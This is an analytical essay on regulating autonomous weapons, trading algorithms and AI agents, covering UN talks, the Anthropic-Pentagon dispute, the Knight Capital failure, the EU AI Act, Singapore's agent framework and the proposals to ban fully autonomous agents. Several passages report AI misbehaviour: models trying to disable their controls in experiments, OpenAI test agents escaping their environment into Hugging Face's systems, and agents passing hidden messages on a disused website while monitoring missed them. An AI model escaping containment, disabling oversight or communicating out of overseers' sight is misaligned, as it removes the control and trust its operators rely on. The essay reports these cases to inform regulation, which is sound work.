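The Phalanx gun on many warships detects incoming missiles by radar and can shoot them down automatically. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and the radar picks it up six kilometres away, the crew has 20 seconds to respond. The gun is autonomous under the directive, but it doesn't need senior approval, because an operator can stop it and it defends a crewed ship against objects rather than people. It also does well on meaningful control, because the crew switches it on only when a threat is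 likely, it covers a small area, and its targets are military by nature.

Even defensive systems of this kind have made fatal mistakes under human supervision. In 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for enemy missiles and shot both down, killing three airmen.

A loitering drone circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Under the directive, it is semi-autonomous if an operator picks a particular formation of tanks for it to attack, but autonomous if the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model. Whether a person has meaningful control also depends on the type of target, the location and the length of the search. A drone that searches for radars over open sea for 20 minutes will meet few things it could mistake for a radar. If it searches for armed men over a town for six hours, it may pass thousands of people, including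 farmers with shotguns whom it could mistake for fighters.

The definitions also differ in how they apply to the drone. The directive's definition depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the UN experts explained that their description depends on what a system can do, not its purpose. A drone that can choose its own targets would therefore count as autonomous under the UN description even if its operators always chose for it. The UN approach is harder to evade, because an army can change its intentions without changing the drone.

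### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. In September 2026 its expert group agreed on elements that a future instrument might contain. The final text affirms that international law requires human control and judgement. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on cuts, which removed references to ethics, design, development, predictability and reliability. The loss of the last two is serious, because limiting where a weapon flies gives a commander little control if its behaviour is unpredictable.

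By then, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including a majority of the treaty's parties. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia replied that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said that these weapons could reduce harm and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Austria warned that separate national interpretations could undermine international law. Russia is right that greater precision could spare civilians, but that is a reason to allow precise weapons, not to let each state define human control for itself.

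On 21 November, the parties to UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without deciding whether it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed treaty negotiations, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to start in 2026. The decision is still some progress, because the experts now have an agreement to draft and a deadline. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block the result.

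### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude models under terms that prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 it demanded that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop either prohibition.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI wasn't reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human in the loop. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable. The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in weapons without human involvement, and that a private company shouldn't dictate how the armed forces operate within the law.

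On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington left a related designation in force while that case continued.

The Pentagon's strongest point is that voters can remove a government that fights badly but not a software company. An army also can't depend on a supplier that might withdraw its product in the middle of a war. In Anthropic's favour, a manufacturer usually knows its product's faults better than the buyer does, and may decline to sell it for a use it considers unsafe.

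The two sides seem to agree about weapons with no human involvement, but the law doesn't clearly forbid them. As the dispute came to a head, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, with a clause that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. How much this clause prevents depends on Directive 3000.09. The directive requires appropriate human judgement but not human approval of each target, and the president has since ordered the Pentagon to revise it.

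### Why nobody approves each trade

A trading firm that sends five million orders in a 6.5-hour session sends more than 200 a second. Prices would change before a person could read one order. Requiring a person to approve each order could also make trading riskier, since a firm that offers to buy and sell shares has to withdraw old offers quickly when the market moves.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in 2010. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them, and to block any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. The broker must control these checks itself, even when the orders come from a customer's software, so a named firm is always responsible for an order. The broker's chief executive must certify the checks every year.

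In the EU, the financial markets law MiFID II and its technical standard RTS 6 have imposed similar requirements since 2018. A firm must test an algorithm before using it and release it cautiously. It must check each order against limits on price, value and number of orders before sending it. After a strategy has executed a preset number of times, the system must shut it off until a designated employee turns it back on. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds, and have a kill switch that cancels all unexecuted orders.

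Suppose a firm limits a program's total position to €5 million. If the program goes wrong and the shares lose 10% before the firm can sell them, the firm loses at most €500,000, whatever the fault in the code. It can therefore set the money aside beforehand without predicting the fault. A kill switch protects the firm less completely because it can't undo trades already made.

### Knight Capital

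Knight Capital, a large American broker, had to follow the market access rule in 2012, but its limits weren't connected to the software that sent its orders. The SEC later reconstructed what happened:

1. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part that tracked how many shares an order had already bought or sold, and didn't retest Power Peg.
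2. In late July 2012 it installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
3. On 1 August, before trading opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
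4. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server ran Power Peg. It could no longer tell when an order was complete, so it kept sending more.
5. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well.
6. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight lost over $460 million and survived only because investors rescued it. In October 2013 it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule.

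Knight made four million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. If a supervisor had noticed the fault after one minute, nearly 90,000 trades would already have gone through. The staff who did intervene made matters worse. A limit that could block orders would have worked far better. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but it couldn't stop the server from sending orders, and Knight ended up with several billion dollars of unwanted positions.

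Limits also work better when nobody can override them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of the order. The trader overrode a pop-up that contained 711 warnings, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of the rest before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

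### Trading systems that learn

A learning system, unlike a fixed program, may find a trading strategy that nobody at the firm chose or wanted. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that such systems might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also warned that they might collude without their managers intending it or knowing about it.

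Pre-trade limits would catch little of this. Suppose several firms' systems each learn to leave a gap of three cents between their buying and selling prices instead of one. Every order is small and within its limits, but outside investors pay an extra cent a share, or $1 million a day on 100 million shares.

A firm could freeze a learning system between tests to keep the results valid, but it would lose some of the benefit of learning. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its oversight report for 2026 that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them. In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the country's financial regulators for waiting to see what happens with AI, and called for AI-specific stress tests. The request seems sensible, because only a test of many systems together could show whether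 they would all sell at once.

### When limits can replace supervision

Many of the limits in the UN draft resemble those that trading firms use.

| Control | Trading | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each action | Maximum price and value of an order | Permitted types of target |
| Limit on the total | Position limits, number of orders | Number of attacks, area, duration |
| Emergency stop | Kill switch | Deactivation or self-destruction |
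| Who answers | Named firm | Chain of command |
| Remedy for a mistake | Sell the shares, pay the loss | Compensation to relatives at most |

These controls suit trading because the harm can be measured in money, capped in advance and compensated. Most of Knight's loss also fell on its own shareholders, which gives other firms a strong reason to maintain their limits. If an army limits a drone to ten strikes, it caps the drone's mistakes at ten, but all ten might kill civilians, and the army can compensate only their families. The harm is also hard to measure because the army holds most of the records and the two sides may dispute who was a civilian.

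The best reply is that societies tolerate deaths caused by other machines. Driverless taxis will kill some people, and regulators may accept this if human drivers would kill more. An autonomous weapon that hit fewer civilians than soldiers do could be defended in the same way. But the case for the taxis depends on hundreds of millions of miles driven on streets where crashes leave evidence. No army has published a comparable record for an autonomous weapon, and an enemy will deliberately create conditions that differ from those in which the weapon was tested.

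The ICRC's distinction between people and objects therefore seems about right. Limits on time, area and target type can replace much of the supervision of a ship's gun that shoots at missiles, but they are a poor substitute for supervising a drone that targets people, because nobody can reverse a wrong decision and a person who surrenders has only a moment to make that clear.

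## Software agents and the proposal to prohibit full autonomy

Regulators can set limits for a trading program, a ship's gun, a robotaxi or software that renews prescriptions because they know what each is for. Users can direct a general-purpose agent at almost any office task, so regulators lack much of the knowledge that regulation by sector depends on.

### Why general-purpose agents don't fit the sector model

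Such an agent has no fixed intended purpose. A company may install it to sort email, use it to compare suppliers a week later, and then have it draft a dismissal letter. It also has no bounded operational domain. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents that operate a computer and browser directly and can therefore do anything there that a person could.

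The agent's tools also change. An agent that has 20 tools and uses one at each step of a five-step task can follow 3.2 million sequences. Adding one more tool creates nearly 900,000 new sequences, which no earlier test can have covered. The company may also switch to a newer model, which could behave differently in every sequence.

Several firms usually contribute to one software agent, including some that only run the platform or supply tools. If the agent sends money to a closed bank account, the model may have misread the invoice, a tool may have returned outdated account details, or the deployer may have skipped a check. An airline, by contrast, knows which manufacturer holds an aircraft's type certificate.

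Companies can restore much of the sector model by narrowing what an agent may do. MSD, a drug company, confines the agents inside software it buys to that software's own system, because vendors may not have exhaustively tested how they act across several platforms. An agent that only pays invoices likewise has a specific purpose and domain. The sector model is least suited to general assistants such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people instruct through chat apps and that launched with limited security controls. IMDA advises companies not to use OpenClaw unmodified in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.

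### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The AI Act does not mention agents as a category. In December 2025 the Commission promised guidelines for 2026 on several topics, including how firms in the AI supply chain should share responsibilities (MLex, *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*, 2025). By May 2026 the Commission had also addressed agents directly (ECIJA, a law firm, *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA*, 2026). The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover agents, so the rules for both apply.

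The firm that trained the model inside an agent has duties of its own. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and for the most advanced models they include addressing the risk of losing control. A model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether the Commission places it in this group. The legal effect of autonomy here therefore concerns the model, and the developer's duties are the same whether a customer uses it to draft letters or to move money.

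An agent's use can also make it high-risk. For example, the high-risk list includes ranking job applicants, even if a company does it with a general office agent. The duties for this use will apply from December 2027. If the agent's developer never intended it for recruitment, Article 25 may legally make the employer its provider. The employer would then have to document and test a system whose inner workings it has never seen. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

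AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* explains that, under the transparency rules, people must be told they are dealing with AI at the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious, and that an agent which interacts only with other machines needs no such notice. The invoice agent would probably have to identify itself when it emails a supplier about a missing order number, but it could pay the supplier €900 without giving notice.

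The Act also prohibits harmful manipulation by any AI, including agents. But it has rules about what an agent may do with a company's passwords only if the use is high-risk. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary", so it may still fill this gap.

### What Singapore and NIST ask for

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI directly addresses passwords and permissions. The country's digital ministry launched it in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

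In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on voluntary guidelines for agents. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers industry-led standards, open protocols and research into security and identity. A concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, mostly asks the public questions. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November the project was still inviting comments, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that some American agencies now use for AI.)

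| | Singapore's framework (IMDA) | NIST concept paper (Booth and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Only the tools and data a task needs, for a limited time, and never more than the person who authorises the agent has | Asks how to set minimum permissions when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions |
| Identity | A unique, verifiable identity linked to a person, department or supervising agent, and kept in a central register | Would adapt existing login standards so that systems can tell agents from people |
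| Approval points | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Asks how to link an approval to a particular person |
| Logs | A record of actions, decisions and interactions | Asks how to make logs tamper-proof and trace each action to a person's authorisation |

IMDA prefers limits enforced by software to instructions that an agent might ignore. If an agent shouldn't delete files, the company should block its access to the delete function rather than just tell it not to delete anything. IMDA also suggests refusing actions by default when the human supervisor can't be reached. Under that rule, an invoice agent would hold any payment that needs approval until staff returned, which is much better than relying on a stop button when nobody is there to press it.

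One of IMDA's case studies shows how Dayos, an automation company, uses approval points. Dayos scored its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake could do, whether it could be undone, and whether human review was realistic. Its AI agent now handles about 60% of requests by itself, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

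The scheme's weak point is its scoring. Dayos puts password resets in the automatic group because it scores them as fully reversible. Staff can reset a password again, but if the agent gave the new one to a thief, staff can't undo what the thief has already read.

The concept paper covers only agents inside organisations, not unknown agents from outside. This is a sensible place to start, since an organisation can issue identities to its own agents much as it does to staff. But the invoice agent may soon correspond with suppliers' agents, and the organisation using it cannot control how those agents identify themselves.

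### The argument for prohibition

Permissions, identities and logs all assume that people should build these agents and then control them. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reject that assumption for the most autonomous kind. The four researchers worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

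1. The more control a user cedes to an agent, the more risk people face.
2. A user who lets a system write and run its own code without predefined limits cedes all control.
3. People can get the benefits of agents from systems that leave them some control.
4. Therefore, nobody should develop agents that write and run code without such limits.

The proposal to prohibit full autonomy ranks systems on five levels, and the ability to write new code separates the highest level from the rest. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level the model chooses between paths, at the third it picks tools, and at the fourth it decides how long to continue. Developers write the functions at all four of these levels, so they can, for example, block contact with outsiders. At the fifth level the model writes new functions, so it could create a way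 to contact outsiders that the developers did not anticipate.

Mitchell and colleagues examined how 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy, fare as autonomy rises. They worry most about safety. Steps that look harmless separately may combine to do harm, and an agent might write a process that gets around a safeguard. They also cite a 1980 incident in which American computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the error came to light only when people compared different warning systems.

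Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they define full autonomy differently. These researchers, at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, use a three-level scale. A system at the first level achieves objectives that people set, one at the second adapts to changes around it, and one at the third develops its own objectives. They call AI fully autonomous if it is at the third level and has no responsible human oversight. They don't object to autonomous AI in general, and they reject any time limit on their opposition to full autonomy.

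They mainly worry that a system might replace the goal people gave it with one that endangers humanity. They cite experiments in which advanced models, strongly nudged to pursue a goal, tried to disable the controls on them. These experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen without the nudge. They also cite OECD counts of reported AI incidents, which rose from below 100 to over 600 after ChatGPT appeared. This is weak evidence about autonomy, because most people at the time were using chatbots that only answered questions, and journalists had become far more interested in AI.

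Some philosophers think AI could never be fully autonomous in this sense, because a rational system wouldn't change its final goal. An agent whose only goal is to pay invoices on time has no reason to adopt a different one, since it would then pay more of them late. Adewumi and colleagues answer that reconsidering one's goals is a hallmark of intelligence. A better answer may be that a system could be fully autonomous without changing its goal. Training could give it a goal its developers didn't intend, and it would then have every reason to keep it.

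### Two different prohibitions

The two papers would prohibit different systems. Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy more narrowly in their text than in their scale. The text refers to code "beyond predefined constraints", but the scale places any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level. CodeBuddy, a programming agent made by the Chinese company Tencent, is a good test of these definitions because it plans, writes, tests and deploys code, but by default needs approval to edit files or run commands.

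| System | No human involvement | Writes and runs new code (Mitchell's scale) | Code without predefined limits (Mitchell's text) | Own objectives, no responsible oversight (Adewumi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Yes | No | No | No |
| CodeBuddy with its approval rules | No | Yes | No | No |
| Unwatched agent that runs any code to reach its user's goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unwatched agent that sets its own goals but has only fixed tools | Yes | No | No | Yes |

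No system in the table meets all four definitions. Neither paper's definition covers the robotaxi, the clearest case of a machine that acts without people. A legislator who wanted to "ban full autonomy" would have to choose one of these definitions, and that choice would determine whether ordinary programming tools stayed legal.

### Does risk always rise with autonomy?

The first premise is plausible because each approval is a chance to catch a mistake. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also treat reduced outside direction as a drawback of more autonomy. But a supervisor can make mistakes too. Suppose an agent gets ten of 1,000 actions wrong, and its supervisor corrects four of those but also overrides eight that were right. There are now 14 wrong actions instead of ten. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar effect in their review of experiments. When the AI was better than the person at a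 task, adding the person reduced performance on average.

Sometimes the danger comes from the person supervising the agent. A fraudster who approves every step of an agent's work keeps full control over it, but the victims would be safer if the agent could refuse.

Supporters of a ban can accept all this and point to the false alarm of 1980. A supervisor who adds eight small errors is still worth having if they also stop one catastrophe. That is a good argument for keeping people in charge of decisions that could kill many, provided they have the time and information to judge, but it doesn't show that every user who gives up control adds to the risk. Mitchell and colleagues' analysis is more mixed than their summary, since they find that more autonomy can bring both gains and losses in efficiency, equity and several other values.

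Whether the second premise is true depends on where the code runs. An agent on a computer with no network connection and no passwords can't pay anyone, whatever code it writes. It might escape, and American agencies take this possibility seriously. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) deals with agents that, without instruction, take significant actions that compromise their operator's controls. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, including monitoring, keeping evidence and notifying the government. Isolation therefore leaves some residual risk, but a user who isolates an agent has clearly not ceded all control.

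### Are the benefits available at lower levels?

Mitchell and colleagues report "no clear benefit" of fully autonomous agents. This seems right if full autonomy means having no limits. For example, it is hard to think of a task that an invoice agent would do better if it were free to empty the account.

The claim fails if full autonomy means writing and running code. Programmers use these agents because the agents can write new code. An agent restricted to fixed functions could run an existing test but couldn't write one for a newly discovered fault. Mitchell and colleagues themselves suggest that greater autonomy might produce new solutions to environmental problems.

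Human approval also takes time. Adewumi and colleagues answer the complaint that people are a bottleneck by arguing that removing them makes them feel redundant. They add that keeping people as overseers is humane even where full automation would be possible and profitable, because it gives workers time to learn new skills. That may be a reason to protect jobs, but it isn't evidence that overseers improve safety. Overseers kept on mainly to preserve their jobs may well check carelessly.

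Practice has also changed since these papers appeared. In February 2025 Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that buy things by themselves, because an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. By mid-2026 IMDA was listing payment and shopping protocols for agents from OpenAI, Google and Alipay. The danger remains, but companies have evidently decided that they can limit it.

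### What a ban would have to specify

A ban on agents with no limits at all would apply to hardly any agents. Even an agent with every password in a company can't use another company's passwords, and a developer could escape the ban by blocking one website. A ban on all agents that write and run code would be too broad. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic analysed in early 2026, so this ban would cover the most common use of agents, including versions that ask permission for every command.

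To avoid both results, the law would have to list the limits an agent must have. It would then regulate permissions rather than prohibit full autonomy.

Adewumi and colleagues' definition is harder still to apply. Suppose a manager tells an agent to reduce late payments, and it decides to renegotiate the company's contracts. This could be a new objective or just a means to the old one, and an inspector can't tell which by looking inside the model. The definition also depends on "responsible" oversight, which Adewumi and colleagues deliberately leave developers and others to work out for each use. The American agencies' description of uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls would be easier to apply, since investigators could compare the agent's instructions with its logs, but they could identify such an agent only after something had gone wrong.

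It also matters whether the law prohibits developing fully autonomous agents or using them. A customer can make a capable coding model fully autonomous by removing its limits, so the developer needn't build a separate version. A ban on development would therefore have to cover the model itself, along with all its supervised uses. A ban on use could cover only the dangerous case of running the model without those limits, but anyone with an open-source agent could violate the ban in private, and the total risk would depend partly on who did.

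### The alternatives

The best alternative to a ban is to limit an agent's permissions in ways that it can't change. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, described to IMDA such a system for its own payroll. Each month the human resources director signs an authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the caps on expenses and the maximum total transfer. Separate secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks any that it doesn't permit. The agent never receives salaries or bank details, so an attacker who takes it over can't extract them from it. The agent could still approve a bogus expense claim below the cap, but the company knows the most it can lose.

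The strongest reply is Mitchell and colleagues' warning about combinations. Permission to read email and permission to update supplier records may each be safe, but together they let someone change a supplier's bank details by sending a forged email. The NIST paper's question about unpredictable actions raises the same difficulty. Fixed permissions suit payroll because it changes little from month to month, but a general assistant would constantly need exceptions.

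Licensing by use could handle part of this. A regulator would approve an agent for named tasks, as Utah does with prescriptions, and ask for more evidence for tasks where mistakes would do more harm. But an agent licensed to sort email may also have a browser and a payment account, and the licence won't stop it from using them. A licence would therefore have to cover the agent's permissions as well as its tasks.

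Holding companies liable for the harm their agents cause avoids the need to define full autonomy. If companies had to pay for all of that harm, they would have a reason to find the right limits themselves, and they know their systems better than legislators do. This works well for misdirected payments but poorly for Adewumi and colleagues' main worry, catastrophe. No company could compensate for one, and because bankruptcy limits what a company can lose, liability deters it no more from killing a million people than from killing a thousand.

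Regulators could also treat autonomy as a design choice and attach duties to each level, as the certificates proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* would. MSD already does this internally. It quickly reviews agents at its lower levels, and before enabling the highest levels it is adding software that enforces its rules while the agents run. Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to adopt levels, along with reliable override systems and ways to verify that agents stay within their limits. The main difference is that they think the top level should be forbidden, regardless of how much documentation a company completes.

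Adewumi and colleagues object that no safety measure so far guarantees safety. They cite Anthropic's report that one training method cut harmful outputs by 95%, which leaves one in 20 of them. But human oversight, which they recommend, doesn't guarantee safety either. In an experiment by Anthropic, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If a safeguard had to guarantee safety to be acceptable, human oversight would be unacceptable too.

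A narrow prohibition could still be useful alongside these measures. Where a failure could kill many people, as in a power grid or a weapons system, lawmakers could forbid anyone to run an agent that can widen its own permissions or that nobody can stop. This would keep much of what is persuasive in both papers. An inspector could check compliance by examining who controls the permissions and testing the stop mechanism, without deciding whether the agent has goals of its own. The burden would be small, because a grid operator has no good reason to let an agent rewrite its own access rights. Coding agents and invoice agents would remain under the ordinary rules on permissions and liability.

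## Why rules on autonomous systems are hard to enforce

Enforcing even a narrow ban, such as one on power-grid agents that can widen their own permissions, takes five steps. An authority has to classify the system, detect that something has gone wrong, attribute it to somebody, prove what happened and impose a meaningful sanction. If it succeeded at each step 80% of the time, and its successes were independent, it would punish only about a third of violations.

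Suppose an inspector is looking into a company that uses a general office agent to screen job applicants, a high-risk use under the AI Act.

### Classifying the system

The company may have been truthful when it first described its agent as assistive. In March the agent ranked the applications and a recruiter read all of them. During a busy week in May, a manager let the agent send rejections by itself, and nobody changed the setting back. The software stayed the same, so nothing prompted a new assessment, and an inspector who visited in April would have seen a supervised system.

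The company could also keep a recruiter who approves every rejection without reading it. The reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment would help a court disregard the recruiter's approval, but only once someone has established how the staff behave in practice.

The AI Act gives providers some discretion to call a system assistive. Under Article 6(3), a system on the high-risk list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person's assessment. The provider makes this judgement and must document it. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it probably wouldn't apply to the recruitment agent. But a provider might describe software that summarises asylum applications as merely preparatory, even if officers nearly always adopt its conclusions.

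New York City has applied a similar threshold since 2023, requiring employers to publish bias audits of hiring software that substantially assists or replaces a person's decision. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The other 373 may have broken the law, used no such software, or decided that their software didn't assist substantially enough. Outsiders can't tell which, because each employer decides privately whether its software meets the threshold.

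Classification is easier when the system is a physical object that needs a licence than when it is an office agent, which has no registration for a regulator to revoke. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a testing permit. It argued that the permit rules didn't apply because an employee had to monitor each car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week, and Uber moved them to Arizona.

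### Detecting a failure

Regulators learn about many failures from the companies responsible for them. This arrangement failed badly in the case of Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull the car over, dragging her about six metres underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

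Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began briefing regulators and showing them a video of the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that connection problems had probably prevented some officials from seeing the dragging, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, also left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. The department obtained the full video on 13 October, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation.

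Cruise later paid $112,500 to the state commission that licenses paid rides and a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

This crash involved an injured victim, emergency crews and a recording, yet the state waited 11 days for the full video. The inspector in the recruitment case has far less evidence. A rejected applicant gets an email and cannot know that the agent rejected everyone with an employment gap.

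Companies can also miss failures in their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* describes how OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents' behaviour, which an unrelated outage brought to light about two months later. In a separate case, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had been passing messages to one another on a disused website, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

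The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system normally has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers an incident must tell the provider and the authorities.

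Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice gives them five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but does no measurable damage. Developers of less advanced general-purpose models have no comparable duty, as CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) explains.

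### Attributing it to somebody

If the inspector does find out about the unfair rejections, four parties could have caused them.

| Party | What it controls | Possible cause of an unfair rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Training | The model rates some surnames lower |
| Agent builder | Standing instructions and tools | An instruction penalises gaps in employment |
| Deployer | Permissions and approval settings | Nobody reviews the rejections |
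| User | The task | A manager asks for "young, energetic" people |

All four causes could contribute to the same rejection, and each party holds records that the others can't see. IAPP's *The OpenAI TanStack incident* argues that a deployer that has a supplier's account of a failure still has to document what happened in its own system.

Even a technically skilled victim may not be able to identify the model behind an attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 records of the intrusion and knew that an autonomous agent had broken in, but it didn't know which model was responsible until OpenAI identified it.

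The law can leave gaps in responsibility between a model's developer and the customers who modify it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. This spares thousands of small firms from duties meant for large developers. But removing a model's safeguards can take far less computation, so a customer who removes them would usually escape those duties too.

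Attribution can also determine which authority supervises an agent. The European Commission's AI Office supervises an agent if the same company provides both the agent and its underlying model. National authorities supervise most others, according to the Commission. An employer that switches from one kind of agent to the other might therefore change regulators without noticing.

### Proving what happened

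Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and both providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Six months is short for harms that people are slow to recognise. If an agent rejects someone in January and they learn in September that others had the same experience, the company may already have deleted the logs.

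A log may also record what the agent did but not the reasons for it. For example, it could show that the agent opened an application at 10:14 and sent a rejection at 10:15, which is consistent with an unfair rule, a fair rule or a malfunction.

The inspector could try to reproduce the fault, but an AI model may give different answers to the same input. If a fault appears once in 200 runs, an inspector who repeats the case 100 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing it. The provider may also have replaced the model since the incident. Under the Act, providers must report an incident to the authorities before altering a high-risk system in ways that could affect the investigation. This rule doesn't help if the provider installs a routine update without knowing about the incident.

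Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to keep old versions of high-risk systems, with their instructions and settings, for as long as people can bring claims. Storing a model costs little compared with training one. But logs of job applications contain much personal data, so companies would need to restrict access to them.

### Making a sanction matter

Cruise's three public penalties came to about $2.1 million. The company lost roughly $2.7 billion in 2023, so the penalties equalled about seven hours of its losses. Losing its permits did it much more harm, because Cruise could no longer run the service that was supposed to earn the money back.

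The AI Act allows larger fines. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €2 billion gains €40 million by skipping a safety test and releasing its model early. The maximum fine is €60 million, but if the Commission has only a one-in-four chance of catching and fining the company, the expected fine is at most €15 million. The fine would have to exceed €160 million to make the violation unprofitable on average.

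The Act also covers foreign developers that sell in the EU, and they must appoint a representative there. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". Without that penalty, a company could do better by hiding evidence of a violation than by admitting it. A developer with no assets or customers in the EU has less reason to pay a fine.

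Political pressure may weaken sanctions too. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reported.

The Act is also hard to enforce for models with downloadable weights. Developers of the most advanced ones must comply with its rules on systemic risk, despite exemptions for other open-source models. But if the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw such a model, copies that people had already downloaded would keep working. The developer also can't see how people use those copies, so it can't report most incidents. Enforcement then has to concentrate on deployers, which are more numerous and harder to find.

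### The first test of the EU's powers

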